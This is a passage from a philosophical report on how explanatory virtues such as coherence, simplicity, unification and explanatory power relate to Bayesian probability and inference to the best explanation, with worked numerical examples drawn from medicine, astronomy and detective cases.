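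Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. If there had been two equally likely suspects instead of ten, their agreement would be less striking, and Shogenji's measure would fall from 10 to 2. If the witnesses have an even chance of being reliable, the probability that Forbes is guilty is 0.92 with ten suspects and 0.83 with two, so the more coherent reports are more likely to be true. If their chance of being reliable is only 0.05, the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.55, so the less coherent reports are more likely to be true. The overlap measure avoids this result only because it gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1.

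A coherentist can reply that this compares final probabilities rather than confirmation. With the unreliable witnesses, agreement raises the probability of guilt from 0.10 to 0.41 when there are ten suspects, but only from 0.50 to 0.55 when there are two, so the more striking agreement confirms more. This reply does not work against Bovens and Hartmann, who keep the prior fixed. Sets A and B both start at 0.1, so the set that ends up more probable has also gained more.

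These results show that greater coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, but coherence could still be a useful sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2006), Thagard rejects the idea that coherence leads to truth by way of probability. He argues that explanatory coherence leads to at least approximate truth when the explanations describe mechanisms. The impossibility proofs do not refute this, because they apply to measures defined by probabilities alone, and the probabilities of a set of claims do not show whether any of them describes a mechanism. Thagard therefore needs a different kind of argument to show that coherent accounts of mechanisms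 tend to be true.

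## How simplicity, unification and explanatory power enter a probability calculation

Coherence combines several explanatory virtues, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a person's credences and how. If the person conditionalizes, a virtue can affect their credences only through the prior or the likelihood.

### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a coin. One is that it is fair. The other is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first is simpler because it has no adjustable parameters.

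Someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence. If the coin is fair, every sequence has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If the bias is unknown, the probability of a sequence is its average over all the possible chances of heads. For a sequence with *h* heads, the average is *h*! × (10 − *h*)! / 11!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

| Heads and tails | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Credence in "fair", starting from 0.5 |
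|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 0.73 |
| 7 and 3 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 0.56 |
| 8 and 2 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 0.33 |
| 9 and 1 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 0.10 |

Both hypotheses have a prior probability of 0.5, so the fair coin gets no head start for being simple, yet an even split still supports it. The hypothesis of unknown bias allows chances of heads close to 0.5, which fit an even split very well, but also chances such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make an even split very unlikely. The probability of an even split on this hypothesis is an average over all these chances. Every number of heads from 0 to 10 turns out to be equally probable, so five heads has a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent if the coin is fair.

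Statisticians often call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. It lowers the likelihood of the flexible hypothesis even when the data favour that hypothesis. After nine heads and one tail, the best-fitting chance is 0.9, which gives the sequence a probability of about 0.039, but the average over all the chances is only 0.009. Using the best-fitting chance would therefore overstate the hypothesis's likelihood by a factor of about four. The penalty grows with more data. An even split in 100 tosses favours the fair coin by about 8 to 1, and in 1,000 tosses by about 25 to 1.

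The penalty depends on how widely a hypothesis spreads its predictions, which is only loosely related to its simplicity. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55. It still has one adjustable quantity, but five heads in ten tosses are now less than 2 per cent more probable if the coin is fair than if the rival is true. Someone who measures simplicity by counting adjustable quantities will therefore often misjudge the penalty.

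### Favouring simple hypotheses from the start

A person might also favour the fair coin before any tosses because it is the simpler hypothesis. If she starts by giving it a probability of 0.8, she ends at about 0.92 after five heads and five tails, and at about 0.30 after nine heads and one tail. Her odds on the fair coin are four times those of someone who starts at 0.5, whatever the results, whereas the automatic penalty depends on the tosses.

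The two also need different defences. Anyone who considers every chance of heads equally likely must accept the automatic penalty or break the probability axioms. The axioms don't require anyone to start at 0.8, so that preference is an instance of the prior claim. Only such a preference could favour Einstein's theory over Lorentz's.

A simple hypothesis cannot have a higher prior than a more general hypothesis that it entails. "The coin is fair" entails "the coin has some chance of heads", so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Similarly, "the graph is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the graph is a straight line or a parabola". A defender of simplicity has to compare the straight line with the parabolas alone, and the straight line can then have the higher prior without contradiction.

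Psychologists have studied a different kind of simplicity, the number of causes in an explanation. In four experiments published in 2007, Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose aliens that had two symptoms. A single invented disease could account for both symptoms, or two separate diseases could account for one each. Participants preferred the single disease when nothing else distinguished the diagnoses, and they chose two diseases over one only when the frequencies disproportionately favoured two. Those who chose a single disease when it was improbable also tended to overestimate how common it was. In the fourth experiment, clear enough information about the probabilities could overcome the preference for a single disease.

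Some invented figures show why this is a mistake. Suppose that, of 1,000 aliens, 10 have the single disease, 150 have the first of the separate diseases and 100 have the second. If the separate diseases are independent, about 15 aliens have both. Someone with both symptoms is therefore more likely to have two diseases than one, by about 15 to 10. The figure of 15 already reflects the need for two causes, so a person who marks the diagnosis down again for being complicated counts the same disadvantage twice. Lombrozo interprets people as using simplicity to set their priors when they lack clear probabilities. That is a reasonable habit, because two independent conditions usually occur together less often than one condition occurs, but it leads to error if people continue it once they know the frequencies.

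### Two images of one quasar

Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, uses a 1979 discovery to show how unification can raise a likelihood. Astronomers found two images of quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, with identical spectral characteristics. Either two quasars happened to match, or there was only one, and the gravity of a massive object in front of it had bent its light into two images.

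Suppose there are 100 equally probable kinds of spectrum and both images turn out to be of kind 37. Neither hypothesis predicts that kind, so each spectrum on its own has a probability of 0.01 either way and supports neither of them. But the two spectra together have a probability of 0.01 if there is one quasar and 0.0001 if there are two. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the single quasar rises to 0.99. (Astronomers later found a cluster of galaxies in the right place to bend the light.)

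Wayne Myrvold's measure of unification, which Blanchard builds on, makes this reasoning exact. It starts from how much two pieces of evidence tell us about each other:

I(e1, e2) = log₂ [P(e1 and e2) / (P(e1) × P(e2))]

This is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, and it is zero when the two pieces of evidence are independent. A hypothesis *h* unifies the evidence to the extent that supposing *h* true increases this quantity:

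U(e1, e2; h) = I(e1, e2, given h) − I(e1, e2)

Confirmation can use the same scale. Let the confirmation of *h* by *e* be log₂ [P(h | e) / P(h)], so that each doubling of the probability counts as 1. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(e | h) / P(e). For two pieces of evidence, it splits into three factors:

P(e1 and e2 | h) / P(e1 and e2) = [P(e1 | h) / P(e1)] × [P(e2 | h) / P(e2)] × the remaining factor

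The remaining factor is P(e1 and e2 | h) / (P(e1 | h) × P(e2 | h)), divided by the same expression without *h*. Its logarithm is U. Taking logarithms throughout therefore gives:

confirmation by both = confirmation by e1 + confirmation by e2 + U

In the quasar case, the first two terms are zero. The mutual information of the spectra is 6.644 if there is one quasar and 5.658 before we know whether there is one, so U is 0.986. This equals log₂(0.99/0.5), so all the confirmation comes from unification. The result doesn't depend on giving unifying hypotheses a higher prior or a bonus.

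The equation depends on the log-ratio measure of confirmation. If we instead use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the confirmation is 6.644, and the last term becomes the difference between how far *h* unifies the evidence and how far its denial does. On both measures, unification contributes to support.

Whether a hypothesis unifies two facts can still depend on priors. Newton supposed that one force, centred on the Sun, governs all the planets. If that force weakens with some fixed power of distance, then the fact that the planets' orbits do not slowly rotate implies that it weakens with the square of distance. This in turn fixes how the planets' periods depend on their distances from the Sun, so two apparently separate facts become informative about each other. But someone might believe only that the force follows some rule, and spread her credence evenly over every possible rule.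 Learning the force at Mars's distance would then give her no information about the force at Jupiter's, and the two facts would stay unrelated.

Hypotheses that explain nothing can also score well on Myrvold's measure. The claim that the two spectra match, with no account of why, makes each spectrum as informative about the other as the single-quasar hypothesis does, so it gets the same score for unification. That is the right result for a measure of evidence, since the matching spectra support the claim that they match, but it shows that the measure does not distinguish hypotheses that explain the evidence from those that don't.

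### One disease or two

Myrvold's measure can also miss a unifying explanation. Blanchard credits this objection to a 2004 paper by Marc Lange, which uses the example of a patient with pleurisy and a rash. Each symptom makes the other more likely because both are signs of lupus. But if we assume the patient has lupus, the rash no longer changes the probability of pleurisy. The symptoms are also independent under the rival diagnosis of flu and Bloom's disease. The measure therefore gives the two diagnoses the same score, although only lupus traces the symptoms to a common cause.

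Blanchard answers that the advantage of lupus comes from its higher prior probability. Suppose that each of the three diseases has a prior of 0.01 and makes each symptom it causes 90 per cent likely, independently of the other symptoms. The probability of both symptoms is then 0.81 given lupus, and also 0.81 given flu and Bloom's disease together. But flu and Bloom's disease are unrelated, so the prior for having both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Lupus is therefore 100 times as probable as the combination, both before and after the doctor sees the symptoms.

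In Blanchard's general formula, the prior of a hypothesis is the product of the priors of the explanations it gives for each fact, multiplied by a factor for how strongly those explanations support one another:

- Flu and Bloom's disease: 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0001. Neither disease makes the other more probable.
- Lupus: 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01. The explanation of the rash is also the explanation of the pleurisy, so if one is true, the other must be.

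Blanchard calls the logarithm of the last factor "explanatory coherence". Explanations can also overlap in part. Suppose someone explains the pressures in two containers of gas using Boyle's law and the volume and temperature of each gas, so that the explanations share only the law. If her credence in the law is 0.25 and the other details are independent, the last factor is 4.

This kind of unification gives lupus no more incremental support than its rival, because the symptoms multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Myrvold draws a similar distinction in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2017). He argues that a hypothesis gains incremental support from making pieces of evidence informative about each other, but not from just tracing them to a common origin. In his view, anyone who thinks that a common origin contributes independently must appeal to a relevant difference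 between people and Bayesian agents. His claim is compatible with Blanchard's, which concerns the hypotheses' final probabilities and not only how much the evidence raises them.

Blanchard's formula also helps with Roche and Sober's version of the case, in which lupus and the combination of flu with Bloom's disease each affect 0.5 per cent of people. If flu and Bloom's disease are independent and equally common, each must affect about 7 per cent, or fourteen times as many people as lupus. The combination then explains each symptom more plausibly, which makes up for its lack of unity. A defender of IBE therefore need not prefer lupus overall. Roche and Sober can avoid this reply by supposing that the two diseases tend to occur together. In that case the combination also has a positive score for explanatory coherence, even though neither disease is a common cause of the symptoms.

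A sceptic about explanation can accept this arithmetic. A patient is less likely to have two unrelated rare diseases than to have one, and a doctor can work that out without considering which diagnosis is the better explanation. Blanchard shows that Bayesian reasoning and a preference for unifying explanations agree in such cases, other things being equal, but not that the preference contributes to the result.

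### Copernicus, Ptolemy and the planets that turn back

Some philosophers want only that agreement. *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, by Leah Henderson, argues that a Bayesian who sets her priors and likelihoods without appealing to IBE will often favour the hypothesis that IBE recommends. Henderson calls this view emergent compatibilism. Blanchard prefers it to using IBE to constrain a Bayesian's probabilities, which seems to him an ad hoc way of fitting explanation into the theory. He complains that Lipton, for example, recommends higher priors for unifying hypotheses without saying why Bayesians need this advice.

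Henderson's main case is the planets' retrograde motion. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but from time to time it stops and moves back westward before resuming its course. On Copernicus's theory, this happens whenever the Earth, on its faster inner path, overtakes Mars. A planet that simply circled the Earth would never turn back, so Ptolemy had each planet move on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. The planet then turns back only if the small circle carries it backward faster than the circle's centre moves forward.

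Henderson suggests that an explanation is better when it depends on the core of a theory rather than on auxiliary hypotheses, which could be changed without giving up the core. The core of Copernicus's theory is that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. If the planets closer to the Sun also move faster, Mars will sometimes appear to reverse direction, whatever the exact sizes and speeds of the orbits. Ptolemy's core alone does not have this consequence. Henderson argues that the likelihoods reflect this difference.

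The likelihood of a general theory is an average over its specific versions, weighted by how probable each version is if the theory is true. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Version | Credence, given the theory | Probability that Mars turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, any orbits | 1 | 1 |
| Ptolemy, plain circles | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ptolemy, with small circles | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ptolemy's theory therefore gives the turning back a probability of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 1 for Copernicus's. The same averaging penalized the hypothesis that the coin had an unknown bias.

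The timing also supports Copernicus's theory. Mars takes about 1.88 years to circle the sky and turns back about every 2.14 years. On Copernicus's theory, the first figure fixes the second, because the Earth gains a full lap on Mars every 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. On Ptolemy's theory, the two figures are separate parameters. If 20 ranges for the interval are equally probable on Ptolemy's theory, the observed interval is 20 times more probable on Copernicus's. This second factor is unification in Myrvold's sense, because the two figures are informative about each other on Copernicus's theory but not on Ptolemy's.

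Together, the two factors favour Copernicus by 100 to 1. Someone who began with equal credences would end up with a credence of 0.99 in his theory. The astronomer who distrusted the theory because it clashed with accepted physics might begin at 0.01 and would end up at about 0.5.

No real astronomer was ever in this position, because astronomers had known for centuries that the planets sometimes appear to reverse direction. Evidence that already has a credence of 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. To apply the calculation, a Bayesian has to ask what credences would be reasonable for someone who knew roughly how the sky looks but had not yet learned the facts in question. The question is sensible, but the answer is partly a matter of judgement.

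The weakest point in the argument is how it divides credence among the versions of Ptolemy's theory. A follower of Ptolemy could say that, if the Earth is at rest, the small circles must turn at exactly the rates that fit the observations. Her theory would then make those observations certain, so Copernicus's theory would gain no advantage from them, and she would violate no axiom of probability. Henderson relies on priors that a Bayesian "might be inclined to adopt" without guidance from IBE, and most people would be reluctant to single out those rates before looking at the sky. If the follower of Ptolemy is not reluctant, criticizing her requires the prior claim or some other limit on rational priors, such as Huemer's rule for choosing a partition.

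Henderson's account is persuasive for people who do spread their credence over the versions, and it gives explanation little role because they would reach the same credences without asking which theory explains the planets better. Lange would find this unsatisfying because he wants poor explanatory quality to be a reason for low credence. But his objection is about why the credences are right, and he would not need to change any of the numbers in this example.

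### Powerful explanations that are improbable

Explanatory power is roughly how strongly a hypothesis would lead someone to expect the evidence. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed this measure in 2011:

power of h over e = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

This measure of explanatory power runs from −1, when *h* rules out the evidence, to 1, when *h* guarantees it, and is 0 when *h* makes no difference to the evidence's probability. P(h | e) and P(h | not e) both contain the prior P(h) as a factor, so the prior cancels and the measure depends only on the likelihood, P(e | h), and on P(e). When several hypotheses compete to explain the same evidence, the one with the highest likelihood therefore always has the most explanatory power.

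In the clinic example from the beginning of the report, the rare disease has an explanatory power of 0.97 for the rash and aching joints, while the common infection has −0.04. Yet the infection is eleven times more probable. Explanatory power is only one part of a Bayesian assessment, and a low prior can still make a hypothesis with high power very improbable.

Power can even rise as a hypothesis becomes less probable. Suppose that one patient in 20 has recently been sunbathing, and that sunbathing raises the probability of the symptoms in people with the rare disease from 0.90 to 0.95. "The patient has the rare disease and has been sunbathing" then has a power of 0.99, slightly more than the 0.97 for "the patient has the rare disease". But its probability given the symptoms is only 0.4 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the simpler hypothesis. Schupbach raises this problem in *On the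 Logical Structure of Best Explanations* for every measure that ranks hypotheses by likelihood alone. Someone who used such a measure to decide what to believe would keep adding details as long as each made the evidence a little more likely.

Ranking explanations by their posteriors has the opposite defect. "The patient has the disease or something else" is always at least as probable as "the patient has the disease", and it hardly explains anything. Schupbach therefore adopts a compromise that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1968:

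goodness of h as an explanation of e = log [P(e | h) × √P(h) / P(e)]

Without the square root, this would be the logarithm of the posterior. Taking the root weakens the influence of the prior without removing it.

Schupbach's main example is Parkinson's disease, which can result from genes, toxic exposures or both. Suppose a patient was exposed to pesticides. One in ten exposed people carries a certain gene variant, and those who do are five times as likely to get the disease as exposed people in general. Adding the variant to the explanation multiplies the likelihood by 5 and the square root of the prior by about 0.32. The product is about 1.6, so the fuller explanation is better by Good's measure. But it is only half as probable as exposure alone, because only half of exposed patients carry the variant.

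Schupbach offers the measure as a guide to which conclusion to infer, and for that purpose some loss of probability may be worth the extra information. But it would be a mistake to infer a credence from it. In the variant of the clinic case where the overlap measure gave the wrong result, Good's measure also ranks the rare disease above the much more probable infection.

Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo's *From Probability to Consilience* shows where power fits in the larger calculation. They divide the logarithm of a posterior into parts. For two facts, leaving out a term that is the same for every hypothesis, the parts are:

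- Descriptiveness: log P(e1 | h) + log P(e2 | h), which is higher when the hypothesis makes each fact probable taken separately.
- Co-explanation: log [P(e1 and e2 | h) / (P(e1 | h) × P(e2 | h))], which is higher when the hypothesis ties the facts together.
- The prior: log P(h), which reflects values such as simplicity that a person can assess without looking at the facts.

The first two add up to the logarithm of the likelihood, and Myrvold's measure isolates the second. The division helps to describe people who weigh the parts badly, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo apply it to conspiracy theories. Suppose two odd events each have a probability of 0.2, whether a conspiracy theory is true or the events are unrelated. If they are unrelated, the probability of both is 0.04, while on the conspiracy theory it might be 0.2, since one plot would produce both. The theory then makes the pair five times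 as probable, entirely because of co-explanation. But if its prior is 0.001, its posterior is only about 0.005. A person who notices how well the theory connects the events but neglects its low prior will be far too confident in it.

Because this division is an identity, it holds for any coherent credences, including those of someone with terrible priors. A Bayesian can use it to say which explanatory value she is relying on, but it gives her no reason to think that simple hypotheses deserve higher priors.

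### Informative theories

If good explanations tend to be informative, the probability axioms may seem to count against them. Bas van Fraassen made this argument in reply to Clark Glymour, a philosopher who held that explaining and unifying phenomena gives us reason to believe a theory. Van Fraassen, in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, starts from two principles:

1. If theory T provides information that theory T* does not, and T* provides none that T lacks, then T is no more likely to be true than T*.
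2. A feature of a theory gives us more reason to believe it only if it makes the theory more likely to be true.

He concludes that "informational virtues are not confirmational", and he counts explanation among the informational virtues. To show that unification is also one, he imagines a country with separate theories of falling bodies, planets, tides, comets and pendulums, whose laws are exactly those that Newton's theory implies. Someone then proposes Newton's theory, which unifies the others but also has consequences they lack, such as laws for planets in other solar systems. It therefore cannot be more probable than the separate theories taken together.

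The comparison is correct, but it does not show that the separate laws fail to confirm Newton's theory. Suppose that, before any evidence, Newton's theory has a probability of 0.1 and the separate laws together have a probability of 0.2. If scientists establish the laws, the probability of Newton's theory rises to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, though it is still less probable than the laws, which are now certain. The theory's additional content can also become more probable. If the probability that other solar systems obey Newton's laws was also 0.2 beforehand, it is now at least 0.5, because Newton's theory implies that they do.

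Van Fraassen also recognizes that his first principle does not cover theories that contradict each other. Most uses of IBE compare such theories, such as Copernicus's and Ptolemy's, or the hypotheses of one quasar and of two. The more informative of two rivals can easily be the more probable. "The coin is fair" is more specific than "the coin is biased by some amount", and after five heads and five tails it is also more probable, at 0.73 against 0.27. It can never be more probable than "the coin has some chance of heads", but those two claims are compatible, so nobody has to choose between them.

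McKay (2023), in *Explanatory virtues and reasons for belief*, argues that van Fraassen's reasoning is invalid once someone states it precisely. He adds three objections to a weaker version that does not claim to be deductively valid:

- It would imply, absurdly, that a theory's fit with the data never confirms it.
- It cannot account for the way confirmation passes from a theory to its logical consequences.
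- It treats a theory and the smaller theories contained in it as competing explanations, which they are not.

The first objection is strong. A theory that implies where Mars will be next month is more informative than one that leaves this open, so if informative theories could never gain support, a correct prediction could not support the theory either. The second is less convincing when confirmation means an increase in probability, because evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis does not always raise the probability of its consequences. Learning that a card is red doubles the probability that it is the ace of hearts, from 1/52 to 1/26, but leaves the probability that it is an ace at 1/13. High probability does pass to consequences, since nothing that follows from a theory can be less probable than the theory.

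The third objection depends on what IBE is supposed to choose between. On Lipton's account, IBE applies only to competitors, so it never compares Newton's theory with a part of that theory. Schupbach rejects that restriction and lets reasoners choose among stronger and weaker conclusions, including parts of the same theory. He therefore has to accept van Fraassen's point that the stronger conclusion is never more probable than the weaker one. Good's measure includes the square root of the prior partly to allow for this.

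One of van Fraassen's examples is harder to answer. Suppose physicists have a theory on which a body's temperature always has the same value as the average kinetic energy of its molecules. They then add that temperature is that energy. Only the longer theory explains why the values always agree. Physicists could hold either theory, but any test of the added claim that van Fraassen can think of would only test whether the values agree. The two theories therefore have the same likelihood, and the longer one cannot have the higher prior, so the gain in explanation gives no reason to be more confident in it. The gain could still favour the identity over a rival account of the same agreement, if physicists had some reason to give the identity a higher prior.

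Van Fraassen thinks that explanatory virtues can still be reasons to accept a theory, which for him means believing that it fits what people can observe and committing to use it in research. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) traces to him the related distinction between epistemic virtues, which make a theory valuable as a means of understanding the world, and pragmatic virtues, which concern its use. Fruitfulness is often pragmatic. Researchers may have good reason to pursue a theory that they can test soon or combine with others they are already working on, but neither advantage by itself raises the theory's prior probability or the probability of the existing evidence given the theory.

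## Explanation as a shortcut, a guide to acceptance or a stand-in for background facts

A theory's fruitfulness can give researchers a reason to work on it but no reason to think it true. Several philosophers take a similar view of explanatory virtues in general. They agree that people reason with explanations, but deny that explanatory merit adds confirmation or limits which credences an ideal reasoner could have. Some regard explanatory judgement as a shortcut to probabilities that people cannot calculate. Others connect it with accepting or believing a theory, and a third group thinks appeals to explanation stand in for particular facts about the subject.

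### A shortcut for people who lack the probabilities

Samir Okasha, Timothy McGrew and Peter Lipton have all proposed that people use IBE to approximate Bayesian reasoning. Dellsén assumes that there are objectively correct probabilities for IBE to approximate, because it cannot approximate whatever credences a person happens to have. Victor's priors, for example, favour convoluted stories, so he would misjudge his own credences if he used simplicity as a shortcut. Like Henderson, Dellsén suspects that these objective probabilities favour explanatory hypotheses independently of IBE.

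The shortcut suits comparisons, provided fit with background knowledge tracks priors and explanatory power tracks likelihoods. It should work well when only one consideration separates the hypotheses, as when the detective ranked the brother above suicide and above a hired assassin.

The shortcut is less reliable when the considerations conflict. Suicide is more plausible beforehand than a hired killing, but only the hired killing explains why there is no suicide note. Dellsén suggests that this difference in explanatory power might be decisive. But if half of the people who kill themselves leave no note, the missing note only roughly doubles the odds of a hired killing relative to suicide. Hired killings are extremely rare, so suicide is still far more probable. The shortcut also fails when people ignore better information, such as the clinic's records. It fails too when one hypothesis entails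 the other, because extra detail can improve an explanation but cannot make it more probable.

Bayesians also want to know how probable the leading hypothesis is. That depends on P(E), which depends on every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose that prior times likelihood is 0.04 for the brother, 0.02 for suicide and 0.001 for the assassin. The remaining possibilities, such as an accident or an intruder, might together contribute 0.005 or 0.1. The probability that the brother is guilty is 0.61 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although he ranks first of the three in both. The detective cannot work out which case she is in from explanatory judgements about the three named hypotheses.

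Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, because a hypothesis more probable than its negation has a probability above one half. But "the brother did not shoot her" offers no explanation of her death, so "the brother shot her" automatically has more explanatory power. The same is true of every other specific explanation. If explanatory power tracks likelihood, the evidence must raise the probability of each of them. Dellsén points out that this is impossible when the explanations exclude one another and cover every possibility, because their probabilities sum to 1 before and after the evidence.

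He allows one exception. People can conclude that a hypothesis is very probable if they have good reason to think that every alternative, including those they have not considered, would explain the evidence so badly that the alternative's contribution to P(E) is negligible. He thinks this is our situation with atoms and natural selection.

For Dellsén, the role of IBE in ordinary cases is to choose working hypotheses. The detective can decide to check the brother's sleeve for gunpowder before looking into his sister's mental health without knowing how probable his guilt is. She only needs to know that he is the most likely of her suspects. It can still be sensible to start with a less probable hypothesis if it is much easier to test or would help answer other questions.

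Critics such as Stathis Psillos complain that this makes IBE philosophically uninteresting, since someone who could do the calculations would not need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Bayesians could also reply that people should not apply Bayesian reasoning when they cannot estimate the probabilities and cannot expect further evidence to make their priors irrelevant. That is reasonable advice about credences, but a detective in that position still has to decide whom to question next.

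### The best of a bad lot

The detective's unconsidered possibilities are a more serious problem for anyone who uses IBE to decide what to believe. In 1989 van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. If the true explanation is not among the candidates, anyone who infers the best one will infer something false, however carefully she compares them. To trust the rule, she needs some reason to think people usually come up with the right explanation, and van Fraassen saw no reason to assume they do.

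One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list is certain to contain a truth, but this hypothesis is hard to assess. "Neither Einstein's theory nor Lorentz's is true" makes no definite predictions, so it will rank last as an explanation, if anyone can rank it at all, even if it covers some unknown theory that would explain the evidence better than either. A Bayesian can give the catch-all a prior, but its likelihood is an average over theories that nobody has formulated. Cabrera notes that one would need to know what the other possible theories are to say how probable the evidence is if Newton's theory of gravity is false. A low prior limits how much the unknown likelihood matters. If the prior is only 0.01, the catch-all can contribute at most 0.01 to P(E), but a person needs some basis for setting it that low.

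Lipton and Alan Musgrave respond by requiring the best explanation to also be good enough. This stops people from believing the least bad of several poor explanations. But nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough", and it is hard to see what it could be. If it concerns explanatory merit alone, Roche and Sober's lupus case is a counterexample, because lupus can explain the symptoms very well and still have a probability just below one half. If "good enough" means "probable enough", people need to know the explanation's probability, which again depends on the catch-all.

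A third response weakens the conclusion. Under Theo Kuipers's rule, people should infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. The truth need not be among the explanations considered, but the rule leaves open how close the best one is. According to *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, Dellsén has also proposed that when several explanations are almost equally good, people should believe only what they all imply. A detective who can't decide whether the killer was the brother or an assassin he hired could conclude that the brother was responsible. But she would still be assuming that one of her leading explanations is true.

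### The only explanation left

Woodward thinks that scientists usually do something more demanding than choosing the best explanation. They assume that a phenomenon has an explanation of a certain kind, formulate several hypotheses that would explain it if true, and look for further evidence that undermines all but one. In this method, called inference to the only explanation, they reject a rival because there is evidence that it is false, rather than because it would explain the phenomenon less well, as in IBE.

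Woodward applies the distinction to two well-known examples. Darwin argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts as satisfactorily as natural selection does. Philosophers often cite this as IBE, but Woodward reads Darwin as saying that no other theory both explains those facts and is true. Traits with no function, for example, are evidence against separate creation. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, cites one of Darwin's cases, the upland geese that have webbed feet but rarely go near water. Woodward's other example is the physicist J. J. Thomson, who could "see no escape" from the conclusion that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles. Douven counts this as IBE too, although Thomson's words suggest that he thought only one explanation had survived.

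The distinction is less sharp than it looks. Webbed feet on a land bird are much less probable on the hypothesis of creation than on Darwin's, but they do not strictly refute creation, since a creator might have had some unknown reason for them. A defender of IBE could describe the same difference in likelihood by saying creation explains the feet badly. The distinction is clearest when scientists have to find new evidence, because they could skip that work if explanatory quality were enough.

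Eliminating rivals does not remove the bad lot problem either. Suppose the detective conclusively rules out suicide and a hired killer. If the unconsidered possibilities contribute only 0.005, the probability that the brother shot her rises from 0.61 to 0.89. If they contribute 0.1, it rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. In both cases one explanation remains on the detective's list, but she has good reason to believe it only in the first. Woodward himself warns that scientists may be wrong to assume that a phenomenon has the kind of explanation they are looking for.

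### Commitment without belief

If a hypothesis would explain a great deal, that is at least a reason to investigate it. In *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, Cabrera treats identifying hypotheses worth investigating as the main purpose of IBE. He distinguishes confirmational virtues, such as fit with background knowledge, from informational virtues, such as mechanism, precision and scope. For example, an account of how water molecules pull salt apart is more informative than the claim that water has some property that dissolves salt, but it cannot be more probable.

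One could remove the informational virtues from the list, but Cabrera objects that IBE would then be just an imprecise version of Bayesian reasoning. He keeps them and changes the conclusion of IBE. On his account, the virtues help to show which theory researchers should accept, meaning commit to as a research programme. Researchers who accept a theory use its concepts to investigate new phenomena and presuppose it when planning their work, but they need not believe it. Probability still matters, because it would be foolish to commit to a theory one knows to be false or very improbable.

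A crude calculation shows how informative but improbable theories can deserve acceptance. Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.6 and would explain one phenomenon, while theory B has a probability of 0.3 and would explain five. If the value of a true theory is proportional to the number of phenomena it explains, the expected value of working on A is 0.6 and of working on B is 1.5. Researchers can reasonably choose to work on B even though they think A is twice as probable.

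Cabrera's account also suits fields whose theories conflict. In the late nineteenth century, biologists and physicists disagreed about the age of the Earth, each relying on well-confirmed theories. Two incompatible theories cannot both have a credence above one half, but scientists could sensibly remain committed to each while they looked for the mistake.

A drawback of this view is that IBE no longer supports conclusions about what is true. Someone who sees the crumbs on the kitchen table concludes that a housemate had a snack, not just that the snack hypothesis is worth investigating. Cabrera can reply that the snack is also the most probable explanation, so Bayesian reasoning justifies believing it. But scientific realists use IBE to argue that the success of scientific theories shows that they are at least approximately true. If IBE concerns only acceptance, that argument shows at most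 that realism is worth pursuing.

### Belief without a higher credence

Explanatory virtues may be able to justify belief without affecting credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that IBE governs outright belief while Bayesian rules govern degrees of belief, and notes that philosophers have not settled how belief and degrees of belief are connected. The simplest proposal is the Lockean thesis, on which a person is justified in believing a claim exactly when her rational credence in it reaches some threshold. If the thesis is right and the threshold is fixed, a virtue can make a theory more worthy of belief only by making it more probable.

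*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* rejects the Lockean thesis, partly because of the lottery paradox. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.99 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. A person's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so the thesis allows her to believe of every ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one ticket will win, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

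The paper also relies on a case from Lara Buchak. Your phone is missing, and either Jake or Barbara stole it. In the table, men and women are equally likely to steal phones except in the first row. The last column gives the verdicts that Buchak and *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* defend.

| What you know | Credence that Jake stole it | Justified in believing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones | 0.91 | No |
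| A witness who is right 90 per cent of the time saw Jake take it | 0.90 | Yes |
| You have been sent pictures that incriminate Jake, so he has a motive | 0.91 | Yes |

On the paper's account, the first and third cases differ in explanatory merit. If Jake stole the phone to destroy the pictures, you understand why the phone is missing and know that it would still be there if nobody had sent the pictures. The statistic about men gives you no such understanding. Explanatory virtues can therefore justify a belief without raising the credence, although a credence that is too low still rules the belief out.

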